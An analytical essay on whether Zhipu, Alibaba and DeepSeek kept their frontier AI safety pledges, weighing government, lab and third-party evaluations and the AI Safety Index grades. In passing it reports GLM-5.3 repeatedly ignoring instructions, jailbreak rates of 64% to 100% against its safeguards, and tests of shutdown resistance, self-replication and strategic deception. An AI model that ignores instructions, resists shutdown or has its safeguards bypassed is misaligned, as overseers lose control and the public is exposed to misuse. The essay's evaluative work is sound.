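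A developer has an incentive to choose capability benchmarks that make its model look strong, but when it reports on danger, it probably has an incentive to make the model look weak. It could, for example, choose a biological test that its model was bound to fail. Outside tests would therefore be valuable even if all three developers published frontier risk results with every release.

V4 Pro scored an estimated 32% on CAISI's hacking puzzles, level with the small, cheap GPT-5.4 mini and far behind GPT-5.5's 71%. The evaluation included no safeguard results. CAISI partly addressed this omission in July, when it compared GLM-5.2 with other Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4.

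UK AISI's results for V4 Pro were more mixed. On the short tasks, the model matched Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out five months earlier. On the simulated network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been among the best models at cyberattacks. V4 Pro sometimes refused tasks, but the refusals delayed the testers only briefly.

At advertised prices, a full-length attempt on the network cost an estimated $1.19 with V4 Pro, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5. Someone could make roughly seventy attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Claude. The extra attempts wouldn't help if V4 Pro always got stuck at the same step, but they could matter a great deal if it succeeded once in fifty tries. Capability scores alone don't reflect cost, so a developer's risk assessment should probably include it.

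In early December 2026, V4 Pro was still the newest DeepSeek model on NIST's list of CAISI publications. The list had nothing on the August update or V4.1 Flash.

### GLM-5.3

Zhipu held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, Axios reported. Outsiders have since supplied much of the information that the model card left out.

In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Barry, writing for the research group Epoch AI, gave it the same ranking in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In October, Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Zhipu's own ExploitBench scores rose by about the same factor, so the company doesn't seem to have understated the jump.

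The security firm Irregular came closer to measuring what an attacker could achieve. GLM-5.3 completed three of the firm's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This way of counting is generous, since the model may have failed most of its attempts, but it is still a fair measure of danger because an attacker can usually try again.

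Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests. This bears on loss of control, which Zhipu's model card doesn't cover.

The most damaging findings about safeguards come from Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu. In a post titled *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Zhipu had said it would strengthen its controls during the two-week delay, but these figures suggest that whatever it did to the model had little effect on the published weights.

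Anthropic sells rival models and has argued that open releases like this one are dangerous, so it had an interest in the result. But it acknowledged that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders, and its capability finding matches those of testers that don't sell models. The refusal figures deserve more caution until a tester without a competing product reproduces them. Zhipu could also respond by publishing its own refusal figures.

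### Biology, Qwen and the Shanghai tests

Most of this evidence concerns cyberattacks, and none of it concerns Qwen. NIST lists recent assessments of GLM, DeepSeek and Kimi models but none of Qwen. CAISI and UK AISI seem to test whichever open model looks strongest at the time. This is a sensible use of limited staff, but it leaves popular models like Qwen unexamined.

Another developer has tested Qwen on biology. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates the risks of Beam, a new open model, in four areas: biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. For biology, Beam's developers also tested twelve other open models, including Qwen 3.8 Max, GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They ran every automated benchmark three times on each model. On several tests they recorded refusals separately from correct answers, so that refusals wouldn't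 be mistaken for a lack of knowledge.

GLM-5.2 was itself one of the three models that graded the answers. If a competitor can run biological tests on Qwen, GLM and DeepSeek for a comparison, Alibaba, Zhipu and DeepSeek should be able to run such tests too.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested models against the yellow and red lines of the framework it released with Concordia AI. Its first analysis, in July 2025, covered cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication and collusion between models. The laboratory found that no model had crossed a red line. Most models had crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and the laboratory could not rule out the same for biological and chemical risks.

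Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated the analysis in February. They narrowed it to five areas, including cyberattacks, manipulation and strategic deception, and examined these in more detail because models had improved and people were increasingly using them as agents.

These analyses come closer to level 4 than anything Zhipu, Alibaba or DeepSeek has published, because they compare results with stated limits. They fall short of level 4 because the laboratory has no say in whether the developer releases a model.

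### How far to trust the results

CAISI is part of the US government, which sees China as its main rival in AI, and CAISI's reports sometimes reflect this. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) discusses security flaws together with censorship and the growing worldwide use of Chinese models. A reader might reasonably suspect CAISI of bias against Chinese models.

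If CAISI were biased against Chinese models, it could understate their capabilities to belittle them or overstate them to make them look dangerous. Its GLM-5.2 assessment includes findings that suit neither purpose, such as the model's resistance to hijacking. UK AISI used its own tasks and reached nearly the same estimate of GLM-5.2's cyber skill. Britain and Japan are American allies, so their agreement doesn't fully rule out bias. Concordia AI is a better check because it is based in Beijing, and its results for V4 Pro pointed the same way.

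The Shanghai AI Laboratory may have the opposite bias, since it depends on the Chinese state and might prefer not to embarrass national champions. But it named DeepSeek models in its warning about self-replication, which is some evidence against that bias.

#### Weights and public interfaces

How a tester accesses a model affects the result as much as the tester's loyalties do. CAISI downloaded the GLM and DeepSeek weights and ran them on its own servers. It warns that results might differ on the developers' services, especially for safeguards, because a company can add filters there. Concordia AI tested V4 Pro through an API, so its results are a better guide to what an ordinary customer can do.

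CAISI tested the American models with their public safety filters switched on and the Chinese models without any added filters. The comparison is fair for assessing the risk from downloaded copies, but not for judging Zhipu's own chatbot.

Neither method shows the worst case. CAISI left the models' built-in refusals in place and calls its safeguard results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the models. UK AISI made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance and thinks it slightly underestimated them. A developer could improve on both methods because it has the training data, earlier versions of the model and staff who know how to get the best performance from it.

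There is also little evidence about how much these models help actual people. Researchers usually measure this by comparing a group that uses the model with a group that doesn't, and they call the difference uplift. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on draft practices for such studies, so the method is still far from settled. It would be unfair to blame Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek for lacking the kind of results that governments are still learning to produce.

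#### Models that change

Outside results go out of date quickly. CAISI completed its work on GLM-5.2 on 8 July and published the summary on 17 July (CAISI, 2026). GLM-5.3 came out four weeks later, and anyone who judged it by the July assessment would have badly underestimated it.

Published weights don't change, so another tester can repeat the work years later, though the results are weak evidence about retrained copies. Alibaba can change a closed model such as Qwen4-Max without outsiders knowing, so testers would need the company to tell them which version they had tested.

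### Whether outside results can discharge a developer's promise

Outside tests can arguably fulfil the purpose of a developer's promise to disclose a model's risks, which is to inform the public. A hospital choosing a model in July 2026 could learn far more about GLM-5.2 from CAISI than from Zhipu, and it may not have cared who did the testing. CAISI's figures were also arguably more believable than Zhipu's would have been.

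The argument fails for the promises about testing. Paragraph I of the Seoul commitments and Commitment II of the AIIA pledge both call for testing before release, but CAISI, UK AISI and Irregular all tested models that had already been released.

An outside group could do the testing for paragraph I, as long as the developer requested it and had the findings when it decided on the release. The Seoul text tells companies to consider external evaluations, where appropriate, when they assess risk. If Zhipu had given GLM-5.2 to SaferAI in May and read the results before deciding on the release, it would have had a good claim to have kept paragraph I.

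Thresholds are a clearer case because only the developer can commit itself to one. Zhipu could adopt the Shanghai AI Laboratory's red lines and avoid most of the drafting. Until it does, those lines reflect only what the laboratory considers unacceptable.

The duties to inform the public are looser. A developer might well satisfy Commitment V of the AIIA pledge by adding a link to CAISI's assessment on the download page. Paragraph VII of the Seoul text requires more, because it covers what the company itself does to carry out its commitments, which CAISI has no way of knowing.

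Letting outsiders' work count automatically would also mean judging two companies differently for the same conduct. Zhipu would be keeping its promises because its models were strong enough to interest foreign governments, while Alibaba would be breaking the same promises because its models had attracted less attention.

Outside findings may add to what a developer has to disclose. Before CAISI's assessment in July 2026, Zhipu could perhaps have said that it didn't know how readily GLM-5.2 would help with exploitation tasks, but it could hardly say so afterward. The assessment came out four weeks before the GLM-5.3 launch, so Zhipu had enough time to cite it in the new model card and explain what it had changed in response.

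## Whether the pledges were kept: the arguments and replies

The argument that Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek broke their safety pledges has four premises:

1. By signing, each company took on an obligation to the public.
2. That obligation includes publishing work on frontier risk, such as a safety framework or test results.
3. The documents released with GLM, Qwen and DeepSeek models don't contain this work.
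4. Nothing published elsewhere makes up for the gap.

If all four are true of a company, it broke its pledge. Only Zhipu signed the Seoul text, so the argument could hold for Zhipu but not for the other two companies.

### Premise 1: signing created a public obligation

In the text the UK government announced at Seoul, the companies "undertake" to develop and deploy their frontier models responsibly. The Chinese title of the AIIA pledge includes 承诺, the ordinary word for a promise. Both lists of signatories are public.

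A company could reply that both texts are voluntary and carry no penalty. That rules out a lawsuit, but the company could still have broken a promise, since people often make promises that no court would enforce. A better reply is that the AIIA pledge is a promise to the industry ministry and its think tank, not to the public. This may be right for the clauses on staffing and penetration tests, but it can't be right for Commitment V, in which signatories agree to inform the public of potential risks.

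Companies also benefit from signing. According to the Future of Life Institute, Zhipu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral gained some credit in its July 2026 index for signing safety commitments, although none had published a framework. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) warns that a public commitment can give the illusion of significant action when the company has changed nothing. A company that accepts credit for a promise can hardly say afterwards that it was only a gesture. Premise 1 therefore holds for all three developers, though the obligation is moral and political, not legal.

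### Premise 2: the obligation includes publishing frontier risk work

Zhipu promised in Seoul to publish a framework with thresholds and to be open about how it applied them. The Seoul text doesn't require full test results with every model, so the lack of a biology score in the GLM-5.3 model card doesn't by itself break that promise.

Alibaba and DeepSeek are harder to judge. They agreed in the AIIA pledge to red-team their models and disclose potential risks, but the pledge doesn't define those risks. Two writers have given very different accounts of what the signatories meant by "safety".

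#### The convergence reading

In January 2025, a month after the companies signed, Singer wrote that a "surprising consensus" on the need for safeguards had emerged among leading developers in China and the United States. He read both pledges as promising tests for severe threats, openness about what frontier models can do, and internal structures to keep those models secure.

The history of the pledge supports him. Its drafters seem to have borrowed wording from the Seoul text, and CAICT later pointed signatories to OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks. The Seoul text is about catastrophic risk, so readers can reasonably expect a pledge modelled on it to cover that risk too.

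There is also some evidence that Chinese developers share the underlying worry. Zhipu's chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The Future of Life Institute found no signature from the leadership of any of the other eight companies in its index, including Anthropic and OpenAI.

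If the drafters knew the Seoul text well enough to copy its phrases, they presumably also knew that they were omitting its thresholds, its focus on severe risks and its promise to halt. It is hard to read those elements into a phrase as general as "potential risks".

#### The political-security reading

Alex Colville of the China Media Project replied to Singer in July 2025, calling the convergence "imagined". He argues that "safety" in the pledge means, above all, the political security of the Chinese state. Ten of the seventeen signatories had input into the national content standard, which had been in preparation since February 2024. He infers that the companies were fully aware of the standard when they signed the pledge in December.

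Colville also asked some of the models, in English, for Uyghur cultural preservation exchange programmes. GLM-4.5 and a version of DeepSeek's R1 replied only with statements about the government's support for ethnic cultures. Qwen3 recommended some programmes but also promoted the government's work. The answers show that political limits affected English-speaking users too. But the developers may still have a broader view of safety, since a company can censor a model and also test it for biological risks.

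His reading fits DeepSeek's published tests of R1 fairly well, because they measured how acceptable the model's answers were. It explains less of what happened in 2026. Political security doesn't explain why Zhipu withheld the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the model's hacking skills, or why DeepSeek paid for tests of whether V4 Pro resists shutdown. But both companies may have become more worried as their models improved, so their later conduct is weak evidence of what they meant in 2024.

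#### What each reading implies

Singer's reading is more favorable to Chinese developers, but it makes their record look worse. If Alibaba and DeepSeek promised to look for severe threats and be open about them, long silences about frontier risk look like a breach.

Colville's reading is more critical of the pledge. If safety mainly means content security, a developer that passed the state's tests and warned users about wrong answers did roughly what it had promised, and the complaint would be that the promise was worth little.

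The wording supports a reading in between. "Potential risks" is broad enough to include a cyber or biological danger that a company knows about, whatever the drafters mainly had in mind. But the pledge doesn't require a company to test for such dangers or publish a framework. So only a weaker version of Premise 2 is true of Alibaba and DeepSeek: they have to tell the public about serious risks they have found.

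### Premise 3: the releases don't contain it

The premise is mostly true of Zhipu. The GLM-5.3 model card gives cyber scores but no threshold, and by its own account Zhipu had no published framework in spring 2026. In its December 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute credited Zhipu and xAI with sharing more about how they assess risk, although reviewers still found that important risk categories weren't adequately addressed. Describing the process provides some of the transparency Zhipu promised in Seoul, but readers still can't tell which result would stop a release.

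The premise is well supported for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max, for which the institute found no reported tests in any of five areas of frontier risk. There is much less evidence on Qwen4-Max. Even for Qwen 3.5 Max, the lack of reported tests doesn't establish a breach of the reduced duty, because Alibaba may not have found a serious risk to disclose.

DeepSeek's record is mixed. In its *Nature* paper, it disclosed an alarming jailbreak result and warned that better reasoning makes dangerous plans more workable. This is close to what Commitment V calls for, although it came eight months after R1's release. The V4 technical report has no heading on safety. DeepSeek reportedly ran internal tests, but the results are unpublished, so they don't settle whether this omission was a breach.

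### Premise 4: nothing published elsewhere makes up for it

CAICT would reject this premise. In its January 2026 report, it presents the July 2025 disclosures as the pledge being put into practice and writes that companies responded "actively" (积极响应). CAICT drafted the pledge, so it should know better than a foreign critic what the pledge was for. If it mainly wanted companies to set up safety teams and learn from one another, the exercise was a reasonable success.

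CAICT also has an interest in saying so, since it organised both the pledge and the disclosures. In the same passage, it notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google strengthened their safeguards when they released their most advanced models. The comparison is not very favourable to the Chinese companies, because those safeguards applied to particular models, while the July 2025 disclosures described how companies organise their work. The disclosures count towards the promise to publish governance measures, but they can't replace the framework that Zhipu promised in Seoul.

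Chinese institutions have published serious work on frontier risk outside the pledge. Elmgren, Singer and Guest, writing in AI Frontiers in October 2025, call the Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework and tests a significant step forward, and note that the laboratory used the British institute's testing software, Inspect. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes a Concordia AI platform, the first in China to focus on catastrophic risks, which tracks models from 15 developers, including DeepSeek, for cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks.

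The public learns a good deal about Chinese models from this work, but a developer doesn't keep a promise when someone else does the work independently. DeepSeek has a better claim to have kept its promises for V4 Pro, because it commissioned that assessment and let Concordia AI publish the results. The results came out in November, after the April release and the August update, so they support its claim on disclosure but not on the promise to red-team before a release or update.

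| Premise | Zhipu | Alibaba | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Signing created a public obligation | True, under both pledges | True, under the AIIA pledge | True, under the AIIA pledge |
| 2. It includes publishing frontier risk work | True: a framework with thresholds | Only for serious risks it has found | Only for serious risks it has found |
| 3. The releases don't contain it | Mostly true; GLM-5.3 has cyber scores | True of Qwen 3.5 Max; unsettled for Qwen4-Max | Mixed |
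| 4. Nothing elsewhere makes up for it | True of the framework, as of spring 2026 | No public substitute for model results identified | False for V4 Pro, though the results came late |
| Does the argument succeed? | Yes, for the Seoul framework | Not shown | Not shown |

Elmgren, Singer and Guest reached the same conclusion about Zhipu, writing in AI Frontiers that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. METR's December 2025 list supports their claim for all three companies, and Zhipu's own survey answer the following spring makes the claim about Zhipu very hard to dispute.

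Their claim doesn't rule out partial compliance, such as Zhipu's delay of the GLM-5.3 weights, and it doesn't cover Alibaba or DeepSeek. Singer's two positions are compatible, since companies can agree on what to promise and then not do it.

### How the AI Safety Index grades the companies

The Future of Life Institute compares nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Its staff collected public documents and survey answers up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best. They judged each company against an absolute standard and decided for themselves how to weight each indicator. The institute averaged the grades in each area, then averaged the areas to get an overall score from 0 (F) to 4.0 (A).

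| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Seoul framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | Published |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | Published |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | Published |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | Published |
| Zhipu | D- (0.88) | F | D- | Signed, not published |
| Alibaba | D- (0.87) | F | D- | Not a signatory |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | Published |
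| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | Not a signatory |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | Signed, not published |

The grades measure safety practice, not whether a company kept its pledges. Zhipu and Alibaba both got a D- for safety frameworks, although only Zhipu had promised one. Citing DeepSeek's F as proof of a broken pledge would therefore misuse the index. The F grades for risk assessment also predate the GLM-5.3 scores and the assessment of V4 Pro, either of which might have raised them a little.

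Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share that concern. A panel with different views might have been more generous. The panel did include a Beijing researcher, Yi Zeng, and the institute gave reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation because it acknowledges that Chinese and American companies are hard to compare fairly. It isn't obvious whether an American company's voluntary promise predicts its conduct better than a draft government standard predicts a Chinese company's.

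Mistral complained to Axios that the index penalises open models. It said that businesses using its models can add whatever safety controls they need, and that outsiders can examine the models freely. This is a fair point about filters and monitoring, which the user of an open model has to supply, but it is a poor reason not to report tests, because a developer can't withdraw an open model after discovering a problem. The same reply applies to Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's smaller models.

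### American companies and the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues studied an earlier set of promises, the eight voluntary commitments that sixteen companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. The researchers divided these into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoting the original text, and gave a point only where a company's own public documents showed it had kept its promise. Two of the researchers independently scored every company, agreed on 75.6% of the 480 judgments, and settled the rest in discussion.

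The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83.3% and Apple worst with 13.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, took the top six places.

The indicators on public reporting are the closest to the Chinese case. All sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, which also helps market the models. Only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) got the point for reporting safety evaluations, although the White House text mentioned evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Chinese developers that publish many coding scores but little about danger are therefore following a pattern that was also common in America.

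The study's evidence stops at the end of 2024, so it is a poor guide to what those companies do now, but its method is still useful. Wang and colleagues gave no point for a limitation that applied to AI in general rather than to a particular model. By that rule, Alibaba or DeepSeek would get no point for disclosing limitations if a chatbot's terms of use warned only that "AI can make mistakes", even if that warning met the literal wording of Commitment V.

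They also stress that a zero doesn't prove a breach. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies hadn't promised to publish evidence of what they did, so some may have kept their promises in private. The same caution applies to the AIIA pledge's clause on red-teaming, but not to the Seoul framework, because Zhipu had promised to publish that document.

Vague wording was a problem even for researchers with a detailed rubric. Their average score for protecting model weights is 17% in one part of the paper and 23% in another, because Palantir gets zero in one and full marks in the other. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. The Seoul text partly does this by setting a date for its framework, but the AIIA pledge mostly does not, since it calls for "appropriate" measures and leaves its baselines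 undefined.

### Western companies' retreats

The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges in their published safety frameworks to pause on their own if their models approached certain red lines.

The Future of Life Institute's full report describes the changes. Anthropic replaced its promise to pause unilaterally with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's revised framework allows it to adjust its requirements if rivals behave differently. Google DeepMind in effect dropped the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and reviewers found that Meta had also backtracked. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of a pause in principle, but only if well-resourced rivals in several countries, including China, stop at the same time under terms that everyone can verify.

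These changes fit badly with the Seoul text. Its signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep the risk below their thresholds, with no exception for when a rival goes ahead anyway. The preamble lets companies change their approach if they explain the change publicly, but that clause seems meant for better methods, and using it to make the central promise conditional would be a stretch. To prove a breach in practice, though, a critic would need to show that a company crossed its threshold without adequate safeguards and carried on.

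Such a case would be hard to prove because the frameworks are vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve of them on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. According to the study, low scores may be natural in such a young field, but vague commitments also make it difficult to tell whether a company has kept them.

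This puts Zhipu at some disadvantage in public debate, because anyone can see that a document is missing, while it takes an expert to notice that a published framework would permit almost anything. But Western companies can be caught weakening their published promises, as Anthropic was, because critics can compare the new version with the old one. Zhipu hasn't published a promise about thresholds that is specific enough to weaken.

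### Whether patchy compliance is an excuse

Zhipu could say that it is unfair to single out Chinese companies when so many others have fallen short. Critics often deserve this complaint. Only three of the eight signatories missing from METR's December 2025 count were Chinese. But other companies' failures don't excuse Zhipu's, because its promise didn't depend on how many others kept theirs.

A more serious argument is that a company that holds back a dangerous model alone may lose its customers to a less careful rival, leaving the public no safer. On this view, safety pledges make sense only if everyone keeps them, and each company is free to stop once others do. The argument has some force as a reason not to pause, since a company that pauses could lose its place in the market. It has very little force as a reason not to publish a framework, because twelve competing companies published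 theirs.

Zhipu's missed deadline can't be explained by Anthropic weakening its own pause pledge. Zhipu's framework was due in February 2025, a year before Anthropic published that change. But the change may well reduce the pressure on Zhipu to publish now.

The comparison weakens the common inference that Zhipu's failure reflects a specifically Chinese attitude to safety. All three Chinese signatories were missing from METR's count, compared with five of the other seventeen, but three companies are too few to show much about a country. The charge that Zhipu broke its Seoul promise also applies to Mistral, a French company that signed the same text on the same day and had also published no framework by June 2026. Mistral received a lower overall grade than Zhipu.
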